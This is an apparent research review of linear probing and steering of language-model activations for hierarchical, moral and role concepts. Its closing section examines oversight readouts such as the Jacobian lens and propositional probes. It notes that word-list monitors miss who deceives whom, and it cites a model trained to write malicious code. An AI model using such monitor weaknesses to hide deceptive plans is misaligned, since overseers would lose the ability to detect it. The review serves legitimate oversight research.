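In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Chanin and colleagues to whole hierarchies, such as the one from Tokyo up through Japan and Eastern Asia to Asia. They studied locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, their directions identified the next level up 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a standard linear classifier.

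The model seemed to use different directions for different domains. A single map for all five domains identified the next level 66 percent of the time, but steering with it succeeded only 36 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for separate maps. The domains still had similar internal arrangements. On a measure that compares the overall shapes of sets of vectors, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and random vectors or ordinary text. This measure doesn't match individual concepts, so it cannot show, for example, that a country in one hierarchy corresponds to a profession in another.

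Some edits to one relation also changed the relations above it. After an edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. In tests of such location edits, however, the country changed as intended only 30 percent of the time and the continent 63 percent. In Qwen3 14B, the directions often identified the next level correctly, but steering with them had little effect on the model's answers. For organisms, the directions were 80 percent accurate, but steering succeeded only 12 percent of the time.

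### Similar relations in distant domains

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of structure-mapping inside language models. Like Gentner's theory, their method compares relations within two domains and does not require the things in them to resemble each other. For each concept, they subtracted the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts about it. They then looked at "moves", the differences between two concepts in a domain, such as the move from icy water to boiling water.

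One test on Gemma 2 2B measured whether the model arranges verbal descriptions of water temperature in the same way as temperatures in degrees. If it does, and the move from icy to boiling water is more like the move from cold to hot water than the one from cool to warm water, then the move from 1 to 100 °C should also be more like the move from 8 to 55 °C than the one from 15 to 35 °C. Across many such pairs of moves, the correlation between the two domains was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

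Corresponding moves in the two domains were almost at right angles, so the domains were similar in arrangement but did not share a direction for "warmer". The researchers found similar agreement for three metaphors, including argument as war, in which "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The vectors came from texts that used each word only in its literal sense. Two larger models gave consistent results.

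But the experiment with the most explicit roles mostly failed. It compared five professions in which, for example, a doctor, patient and clinic correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions agreed more than expected by chance. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions were so alike that other similarities hid the analogy. The small number of roles also limited the test, and the models may not arrange such roles consistently.

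Even the successful comparisons fall short of full structure-mapping. The researchers chose which concepts should correspond, and differences between vectors don't separate predicates from their arguments the way the notation CONSENT(Ana, ENTER(Ben, room)) does. The researchers also did not show that the models use the similar arrangements to draw analogies.

Even with a similar arrangement, a linear probe trained on rooms might not work for bicycles. If valid consent differs from invalid consent by (1, 0) for rooms and by (0, 1) for bicycles, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives the same score to valid and invalid consent to using a bicycle.

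### Circles, spirals and rings

The strong linear representation hypothesis has counterexamples besides the circle of weekdays. Lee and colleagues list models that arrange numbers or chemical elements in spirals, and a recurrent network (an older type of model that reads text one token at a time) that stores a token's position in concentric rings.

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a model's activations, a linear probe can detect the weekend, because a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days unless the activations contain further information. If the activations form concentric rings, a linear probe cannot even separate the inner ring from the outer one, because any line with the whole inner ring on one side also has part of the outer ring on that side.

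The layer may also matter. Most mathematical arguments for linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues consider the reason for this an open problem.

### Black and white, mine and yours

The Othello experiments show that the choice of labels can determine whether a representation looks linear. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a network trained to predict legal moves had learned the positions of the discs, but that linear probes recovered them poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then tried different labels on the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

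| Probe | Labels for each square | Accuracy, depending on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 91–99.6% |

"Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then:

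| Disc | Turn | c | t | m | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | Mine |
| Black | White | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yours |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 | Yours |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | 1 | Mine |

In every row, m = ct and c = mt, so each label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the other label and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. Neither way of describing a disc is inherently more linear, because what a linear probe can read depends on what the network stores. If the network stores m and t separately, the probe can read "mine" but not "black", and the reverse is true if it stores c and t.

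On black's turns, "black" and "mine" refer to the same discs. A colour probe trained only on those turns could be almost perfectly accurate on them, but it would mistake black discs for white ones on white's turns. A consent probe trained only on rooms that Ana owns has the same problem.

The choice of labels matters for consent in the same way. When either Ana or Ben owns the room and one of them consents, a model might store who owns the room and whether the owner consents. A linear probe could then read whether the consent is valid, but not who gave it. If the model instead stored who owns the room and who consents, a probe could read who gave consent, but not whether it is valid. Nanda and colleagues warn that a network may not use the categories that seem natural to people, so researchers should try several labellings before concluding that a concept has no linear representation.

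The Othello network also used the information that the probes detected. When the researchers added a direction to the network's activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves mostly fitted the altered board, averaging 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the change. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later found that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board.

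From about the middle of the game, however, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where linear probes could read every square, so it did not always need a complete board to compute them. A model might likewise compute whether something is permitted before a probe can read all the facts the answer should depend on.

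## Probing and steering experiments on moral concepts in models

Several studies from 2026 probed language models for moral concepts, and most of the probes were accurate. How much we can infer about consent from this accuracy depends on how the texts the probes had to separate differed. If the immoral sentences contain "betrayed" and the neutral ones contain "greeted", a probe can separate them by detecting a word, without any information about who betrayed whom.

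### Probes for moral foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of the six themes in moral foundations theory. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences and tested on another eight. Each pair had one moral and one neutral sentence, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

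Each of the six probes classified all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. Even in the first of the 16 layers, no probe got more than one of its 16 test sentences wrong. The model has done little to combine the words of a sentence by then, so the probes probably relied on individual words. A companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that a classifier given only the words in each sentence, without their order, was 86 percent accurate on the same 240 pairs.

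The main subject of the August paper was how the six directions relate to each other. Their average cosine similarity would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector of moral content, and close to 0 if the themes had nothing in common. It was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral features such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The moral probes therefore have something in common, but most of what each one detects is not shared with the others.

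Different moral themes may have emotional intensity in common, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson raises this possibility but did not test it. The directions also depend heavily on the data. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, directions calculated from 30 published vignettes had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions for the same themes from the original sentences. Directions for different themes within the original data, calculated the same way, had an average similarity of about 0.41. A theme's direction was thus usually closer to those of other themes in the same data than to that of the same theme in different data. Noise probably explains part of this, since there were only five vignettes per theme.

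Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for 15 kinds of moral dilemma, one for each pair of themes. In a dilemma between care and authority, for example, a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2 percent. But this average uses each probe's accuracy at the best of 16 layers, and each probe was tested on only four pairs of sentences.

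If a model represented a dilemma as a mixture of two themes, the direction for dilemmas between care and authority would lie in the plane containing the directions for care and authority. To measure how closely this holds, Reblitz-Richardson projected each dilemma direction, scaled to length 1, onto the plane of its two themes and squared the length of the result. This gives 1 for a direction inside the plane and 0 for one at right angles to it. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes of two other themes and 0.001 for random directions. The dilemma directions therefore reflect their own two themes, but on average about 88 percent of their squared length lies outside the plane of those themes.

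Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself. The experiment cannot establish this, because the probes only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences. The dilemmas are short stories, while the sentences for single themes are plain statements, and the paper attributes part of the difference between their directions to style. A better comparison would use a story in which the rules allow the nurse to give the painkiller, so that care and authority are both present but do not conflict.

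### Mild words in context

Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper also includes a data set that makes vocabulary less useful for classification. In its 200 pairs, a mild word changes the moral meaning of an act. Someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother, or a man gives his last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The classifier given only the words was 63 percent accurate, while a linear probe on OLMo-2 1B reached 86 percent. When trained on three of the four kinds of pairs and tested on the fourth, the probe was still 85 percent accurate, compared with 60 percent for the word classifier.

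This is good evidence that the probe uses more than a list of words, but it could still be using another shortcut. The word classifier treats "safe" and "protect" as unrelated, whereas a language model gives them similar vectors. A probe could learn from "protect" and "humiliate" that pleasant words go with moral acts, and apply this to "safe" and "hurt". The pair about bread counts against this explanation, because being wealthy is more pleasant than being hungry. A researcher could settle the matter by comparing the probe with a classifier that receives the average of the word vectors in each sentence.

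One of the four kinds has the name "role reversal". The word classifier did worst on it, at 57 percent, while the probe still reached 85 percent. But the paper's example does not exchange anyone's role. A judge accepts a gift to free a prisoner, who is "innocent" in one sentence and "guilty" in the other. The judge and the prisoner keep their roles, and only an attribute of the prisoner changes. (The labels are also debatable, since many people would call both judges corrupt.)

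Copies of OLMo-2 1B from many points in its training are public, so it is possible to see when probes become able to separate each kind of pair. Probes for pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted" passed 70 percent accuracy after 1,000 training steps, and those for pairs with mild words did so after about 5,000. The model may learn moral vocabulary before it learns to use context, but Reblitz-Richardson points out that the same order would appear if the pairs with mild words were just harder to separate.

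### Values in stories and online posts

A probe that works on very different texts is less likely to depend on particular words. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, and tested them on concrete events. The language model GPT-4o first wrote 400 sentences about each value, each of which had to name it, and 400 about unrelated subjects. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The probes learned to predict these scores from the activations of six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

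On average, each probe gave higher scores to events involving its own value than to events involving the others. In one event, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours working out what it contains. The description illustrates curiosity without using the word, so the scores did not depend on the value being named. They could still have depended on the topic, because mysteries and discoveries often appear in texts about curiosity.

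The labels also measure whether a passage is relevant to a value, not whether anyone respects that value. A passage about unequal pay is as relevant to equality as one about equal pay, so a good probe should give both a high score. Such a probe would detect what Gentner and Kurtz call a thematic grouping. The same method worked on a list that included equality and cooperation, which are relational, and rest and satiety, which look like attributes, as we would expect if the probes detected topics.

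In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and another 200 or so about breaches of social convention. They computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average activation for the other scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then tested whether Reddit posts that human readers had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction.

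In all seven models without instruction training, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher than the comparison posts, as expected. The differences were often small. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation had little more than a 55 percent chance of scoring above a comparison post, even at the best layer. The comparison posts describe breaches of convention, a useful control that prevents a direction from simply separating bad behaviour from neutral behaviour. But posts about care and posts about loyalty still differ in topic, such as illness and friendship.

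Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence for the view that morality has several foundations, and against the dyadic account, in which people judge every act by whether an agent harms a patient. But the result is compatible with both views, because a model could have different directions for harm to a child and harm to a country even if people judged all these posts by the harm they perceived.

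### Ethical theories and legal principles

Two studies from March 2026 used ethical theories as labels. In one, *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on the five parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions about duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. They used six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy ranged from about 84 percent for consequences to 95 percent for virtue. Probes trained on one part often failed on others. A probe for duty was 67 percent accurate on virtue, and a probe for common sense was 51 percent accurate on justice, about the same as guessing.

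Xu and colleagues conclude that the models do not reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad, but the probes' failures on two parts of ETHICS are compatible with such a scale. Even a probe that perfectly separated good from bad would fail on both parts. In the part on virtue, the task is to judge whether a behaviour shows a particular trait, so the correct answer for a lie and the trait "dishonest" is yes, even though lying is bad. In the part on consequences, the task is to judge which of two events is preferable, and the researchers randomised which one came first.

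The virtue questions resemble a matching condition, because the trait has to fit the behaviour. An accuracy of 95 percent might therefore mean that the model had already compared the two by the point where the probe read the activation. However, a probe can also score well by always giving the most common answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used a sample of virtue questions in which 88.3 percent had the same answer. If Xu and colleagues' test questions were similarly unbalanced, 95 percent would be only a modest improvement over giving that answer every time.

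Xu and colleagues later reworded the questions without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the new versions correlated only weakly with those for the originals. A probe for the moral content should have made similar predictions for both versions, so this is the most direct evidence in these studies that moral probes can depend on wording.

Huang and colleagues studied the ethical theories that models use in their reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps. Another language model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories, and a linear probe predicted this division from the activation at the step's last token. The probe's error, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, was 22 percent lower for Llama and 17 percent lower for Qwen than the error from always predicting the average for that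 step. The improvement is moderate, and vocabulary could explain it, because a model that has just written about duties or consequences will have those words in its context.

*How post training shapes legal representations* describes a search for legal principles in Supreme Court opinions. A court has to decide whose right or duty prevails, but its opinions usually also name the principles they apply and cite earlier cases about them. Unless researchers remove these passages, a probe can identify the area of law without representing who has the right. A more demanding test would give the model only the facts of a case, in two versions that swap the parties' positions.

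### Changing the activations

Yu and colleagues added the directions for moral foundations to the activations while models answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions clearly influence how highly a model rates care or loyalty on the questionnaire, but the questionnaire does not test whether they help the model identify who owes care to whom.

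Zhang and colleagues found that steering changed a model's judgments about whether a concrete event was relevant to a value, and its choices between two actions, but not its judgments about abstract descriptions. They suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the model was already almost certain about nearly all the abstract descriptions, so steering had little room to change its answers. For the concrete events and choices, the researchers had removed the cases where the model was nearly certain.

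Other steering experiments were less successful. When Xu and colleagues steered along their probes' directions, the models changed how often they chose answer A over answer B but did not answer moral questions more accurately. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning consistently within one ethical theory was associated with slightly higher accuracy before steering. Steering strengthened this association in Qwen and removed it in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding or removing the direction for one theme mostly affected that theme, but did not compare this with the effect of random directions.

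The strongest causal evidence comes from *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), which tested whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as correct grammar. The test used 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. One set described donating a kidney to a stranger, with and without grammatical errors, and another described selling counterfeit cancer medication. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. The model rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning children −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

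To find a direction for morality, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 48 immoral sentences from the average for 48 moral ones. If x is an activation and m is this direction, scaled to length 1, their intervention was:

x′ = x − α(m·x)m

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the activation that lies along m. The main tests used α = 2, which reverses that part. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the intervention lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings of 464 moral scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. It also made the model better at judging grammar and raised the correlation between its ratings of economic value and the real prices of objects from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

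A single direction contributed to the model's moral ratings and also interfered with its other ratings. But a correlation of 0.68 is still substantial, so the model must have had other information about morality that the intervention did not remove. The example sentences that Cho and colleagues give all begin with "I", so the speaker is always the person who acts. The direction could reflect how good or bad an act usually is, without encoding who did it to whom.

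### What the data hold fixed

The table shows what a probe could have used in each data set.

| Data | What differs | Could vocabulary or topic be enough? | Does it exchange roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral pairs | Usually one morally loaded word | Mostly: words alone give 86% | No |
| Pairs with mild words | One or two mild words | Partly: words alone give 63% | No |
| Dilemmas | A moral story or a neutral sentence | Probably | No |
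| Vignettes and Reddit posts | The moral theme | Probably | No |
| Descriptions and events in BACH-V | The value involved | Probably | No |
| ETHICS | The answer to a moral question | Partly: rewording changes the predictions | Not systematically |
| Models' reasoning steps | The ethical theory in the argument | Probably | No |
| Sentences crossing morality with grammar or price | The act, the errors or the object | Probably, for morality | No |

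None of these studies keeps the participants and the act fixed while changing only who consented, who owed something or who received it. They show that linear probes can detect moral themes and vocabulary, and sometimes the effect of context, but none tests whether a linear probe can detect valid consent.

### A test with four cells

Cho and colleagues varied morality and grammar independently so that neither could stand in for the other. The same approach would work for ownership and consent. Each passage could have this form:

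"Ana owns the room and Ben owns the garage. Chloe asks to enter the room. Ana agrees and Ben objects. Chloe enters the room."

Exchanging the owners, the responses or both gives four cells:

| | Ana agrees, Ben objects | Ben agrees, Ana objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana owns the room, Ben owns the garage | Valid | Invalid |
| Ben owns the room, Ana owns the garage | Invalid | Valid |

All four passages contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that only counts words can do no better than chance. Names, agreement and ownership also appear equally often in valid and invalid cases. The order of the clauses should vary, because otherwise the consent would be valid whenever the names appeared in the same order in the first and third sentences. In half the sets, Chloe should enter the garage instead of the room, which reverses all four labels.

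Researchers should train the probe on some names and test it on others. A harder version would also use new kinds of property, such as boats and bicycles. They should read the activation at the end of the passage and again after adding the question "Was Chloe allowed to enter?"

A good score for this test is the share of sets in which the probe classifies all four passages correctly. This share must be zero if the activation only adds separate contributions from the owner and the person who agrees. Random guessing would get all four right in one set out of 16. Average accuracy would be a poor measure, because a probe can reach 75 percent without detecting the match.

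Several controls would help explain a success or a failure:

- **The model's own answer.** If the model cannot tell whether Chloe was allowed to enter, a probe's failure shows nothing about linear probes.
- **Separate probes for the owner and the person who agrees.** These would show whether the activation contains the facts that the model has to compare.
- **A probe that multiplies activation values.** It could detect a match between two people even if the network has stored them separately.
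- **An untrained network.** If the probe succeeds there too, it does not depend on anything the model has learned.
- **Delegated authority.** In some passages, Ana should authorise Ben to decide who enters her room. Ben's agreement then counts, even though he is not the owner.

The possible results would have different meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The linear probe fails, but the multiplying probe succeeds with new names | The network has stored the owner and the person who agrees without a linearly readable comparison. Claim 2 holds at this point in the network. |
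| The linear probe succeeds only with names from its training data | The probe has memorised cases, or the network uses different directions for different people. |
| It succeeds only after the question | The model makes the comparison when asked, so a probe on the original passage would miss it. |
| It succeeds with new names but fails on delegated authority | The network has detected that the owner agreed, which is not the same as valid consent. |
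| It succeeds with new names, new property and delegated authority | The network has computed a general verdict. Claim 2 is false for this concept at this point in the network. |
| Every probe fails, but the model answers correctly | The information may be at another token or in a form that none of the probes can read. |

If the linear probe succeeds, researchers should also test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. If it does, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations should change its answer to "Was Chloe allowed to enter?" but not its answer to "Who owns the room?" Researchers should compare this with the effect of adding a random direction of equal length.

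The design also works for other norms. For promises, it could cross who promised to water the plants with who should have watered them according to a complaint, so that the complaint is justified only when it names the person who promised. For fair pay, it could cross who worked longer with who was paid more.

### A single direction for the verdict

A defender of linear probes could reply that moral judgment needs only the model's verdict, which an earlier layer can store as a single number. An overseer can read this number to learn whether the model considers the entry permitted, without reconstructing the facts behind it.

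There is some evidence that models work this way. The direction found by Cho and colleagues affected moral ratings across hundreds of scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues in which a single direction controlled whether models refused a request, a yes-or-no decision that can depend on many facts about the request.

The four-cell test could check this reply without training a new probe. Researchers could take a moral direction from sentences like those of Cho and colleagues and score the passages about Ana and Ben along it. If the model has computed a verdict, the passages with valid consent should score higher. Memorised names could not explain this result, because the direction would come from sentences about other people and other acts. If the scores were the same, the direction might track only whether an act is usually good or bad, or the model might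 not yet have computed a verdict for this entry.

A general direction for good and bad could also respond to the wrong kind of goodness or badness. In Qwen2.5-7B, immoral content lowered the ratings of correct grammar, so a low score on one kind of goodness may come from a lack of another. An overseer using it to look for invalid consent might get a false alarm from a passage in which the owner freely agrees to something unpleasant.

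The reply works best when a passage contains only one act. Suppose Ana lets Ben into her room but refuses Dev, and both enter. The model must represent two verdicts and which person each applies to. If it just adds "permitted" and "forbidden" to the same activation, the result is the same as if Dev had permission and Ben did not. A linear probe could still tell the two cases apart if the network stored each verdict at the token for the relevant person, or used different directions for the two entries.

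## Tests of readouts proposed for oversight

If Claim 3 is right, oversight built on linear probes will miss norms and values. The tests closest to this prediction use deception or simpler relations, such as who treated whom, instead of consent or obligation. The readouts they test turn activations into scores, lists of words, propositions or whole sentences.

### Reading an activation as a list of words

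In July 2026, a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed a readout that needs no labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, at that point or later in the text. It works as follows:

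1. Choose a layer and calculate how small changes in its activation would affect the final layer's. As in the linear maps for relations, these rates of change form a matrix, called a Jacobian.
2. Average this matrix over many positions in 1,000 passages. The result, J, is the same for every text.
3. Multiply a new activation h by J, then by U, the matrix that the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next word.
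4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top few.

If we ignore a normalisation step, the Jacobian lens scores each token as v·h, where v is that token's row in the matrix UJ. The lens is therefore a set of linear probes, one for each token, whose weights come from how activations affect the model's output, not from labelled examples.

The lens can reveal steps that a model does not write down. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. When they asked it to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby.

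Only a few of these word vectors are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding a small number of word vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a concept's vector typically contains 6 to 7 percent of its variance, but it strongly affects the model's reports. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was swapped. They compare J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, a system that makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once.

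An overseer could use the lens to get a readout in ordinary words that takes little compute. In a model trained to write malicious code, the top words included "secretly" and "trick". In another case, the lens showed that a model recognised a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or document to give the model unauthorised instructions. The word "trick" would fit both cases, so an overseer could not tell from that word alone whether the model is tricking someone or someone is trying to trick the model.

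Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts relate to each other. They think the lens could help flag transcripts for review, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. One reason is that a plan's key concept may have no single-token name.

Improving the lens would not necessarily solve the problem with roles. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that largely discards the activations that produce poor readouts. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But it still scores single tokens with one matrix per layer, so its output is a list of words with no place to record who did what.

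### Roles in the word list and in the whole activation

The J-space might still contain role information that the list of words does not show. Dawlah and colleagues tested this possibility. The example about a model and a user deceiving each other motivated their study, but the sentences they tested describe ordinary acts. They varied a person's role and position independently, as in this set:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Preference for "doctor" |
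|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

As before, the patient is the person acted on. To get the numbers in the last column, the researchers asked a model who had treated someone. Each number is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so it is positive when "doctor" is more probable. The model gave the correct answer the higher probability for all four sentences.

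The main test had 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. The researchers ran them through three models and took activations from about three quarters of the way through each model. They split each activation into a J-space part, built from 16 word vectors, and everything else. The table shows how accurately linear probes read the roles at the end of the sentence, where guessing would score 0.50.

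| What the probe received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| A random slice with as many dimensions as the J-space part | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| The J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Every row uses linear probes, and only their input changes. The probes decode the roles almost perfectly from the whole activation, and nearly as well from the part that the Jacobian lens leaves out. The failure in the last row therefore comes from reducing the activation to a few words, not from using a linear probe.

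The J-space part is small, so its size could have explained the low accuracy. But a random slice of the same size contained slightly more role information. This comparison is not quite even, because the random slice uses the same directions for every sentence while the 16 word vectors can change from one sentence to the next. More complex probes did not help either. A probe that multiplied activation values scored 0.522 on the J-space part in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.449 in Gemma-3-12B. (These two figures come from the token for the person in question, which the researchers call the entity token.)

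### New pairs of people

The accuracies near 1 come from tests on the same pairs of people used to train the probes. When the researchers trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the whole activation and 0.320 for the J-space part. A probe that had only learned whether the doctor or the nurse acted would score near 0.50 on drivers and passengers, so failure to generalize across pairs does not explain scores this low.

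Dawlah and colleagues attribute the low scores to their test setup, because accuracy fell below chance whichever part of the activation the probe received. All three models also produced the same figures, which would be unlikely if the networks were the cause. The researchers do not say which feature of the setup was responsible.

At the entity token, probes on the whole activation did somewhat better with new pairs, scoring between 0.594 and 0.644. Probes on the J-space part scored between 0.510 and 0.524. The researchers conclude that the whole activation contains a general code for roles that the J-space lacks.

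The scores for the whole activation look less weak given what the models have processed by that point. These models process text from left to right, and "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor". The activation at "doctor" is therefore identical in the two sentences, and no probe can tell the roles apart there. A probe can recover the roles at this token only when the doctor comes second, so the highest possible accuracy is 75 percent for a set of four sentences like the one in the table.

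In Qwen3.6-27B, a linear probe on the random slice scored 0.713 on new pairs, compared with 0.594 for a probe on the whole activation. A probe on a fixed slice is equivalent to a probe on the whole activation that gives no weight to the other directions, so weights that score about 0.71 on the whole activation must exist. Training did not find them, perhaps because the extra dimensions let the probe rely more on details of the pairs it had seen.

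If a deception probe does badly on new people, an overseer should vary the people in its training passages before concluding that linear probes cannot detect the relation.

### Changing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also tested whether the models use the J-space to assign roles. For each person, they found a direction intended to represent being the agent, then pushed the activation toward or away from it. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way raised the preference for that person by 0.94, and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.99. A random push of the same size changed it by −0.01.

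Such a push might only make the model more likely to say "doctor", regardless of the doctor's role in the sentence. To rule this out, the researchers looked at the gap in preference between the two roles. In the example, the average preference for "doctor" is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. Adding 1 to all four numbers would not change the gap, but a push that makes the model treat the doctor as the agent should mostly raise the two negative numbers and so shrink it.

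The pushes did not change the gap more than a control that used the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, making the push four times as strong increased its effect on the gap more than tenfold, but the control's effect grew by a similar factor.

This is weak evidence that the J-space plays no part in assigning roles, because Dawlah and colleagues' check on the strength of their edits failed. Swapping the word vectors for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the model more likely to name the other person, but the probability changed by at most 0.0048, below the 0.05 they required. Gurnee and colleagues had changed models' answers with similar swaps at every token position. Dawlah and colleagues edited only one position in one layer, which may have been too weak to affect the roles. The method they describe also fits the role directions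 to activations without restricting those directions to the J-space.

Removing information from the J-space had a clearer effect in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Deleting the ten most active word directions at the entity token lowered its accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while deleting ten random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. The model still identified which person matched a professional cue 92 percent of the time, so the deletion had not simply removed the information about who was in the sentence. Three versions of the lens gave similar results.

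Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no damage. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on roles fell from 0.883 to 0.736, but the model also got worse at matching people to professional cues, so this test could not isolate the effect on roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three models with instruction training, and it was larger than Gemma-3-12B. Either difference could explain its result, although Qwen3.6-27B is about the same size and did not show the effect.

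Grammar might explain how removing the J-space can damage roles that a probe cannot read from it. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the most active words included "Passive". The doctor is the agent when named first in an active sentence or second in a passive one, so the role is an exclusive or (XOR) of position and voice. The J-space could contain information about voice that the model needs to work out the role, even if it does not contain the role itself, but nobody has tested this explanation.

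Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor built on the word list would respond similarly whether a model plans to deceive a user or a user plans to deceive a model. Their probing results make this plausible, but they did not test sentences about deception or transcripts like those an overseer would read. An overseer who also has the transcript can use it to work out who is deceiving whom.

### Adding a binding step

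Another approach is to read concepts with simple probes and then determine which ones belong together. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt call these propositional probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they recover two propositions:

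- WORKS-AS(Greg, nurse)
- WORKS-AS(Laura, physicist)

The first step applies simple probes to each token to detect names, occupations and other items from fixed lists. This step alone produces an unconnected list of concepts, such as Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist. The second step compares the activations x and y at two tokens using a score that, in simplified form, is the bilinear expression xᵀMy. The matrix M picks out a "binding subspace", a part of the activation in which tokens that belong together are similar because the model's binding identifiers mark both members of a pair. If "Greg" scores higher with "nurse" than with "physicist", the method records that Greg is a nurse. This second step makes the complete readout nonlinear.

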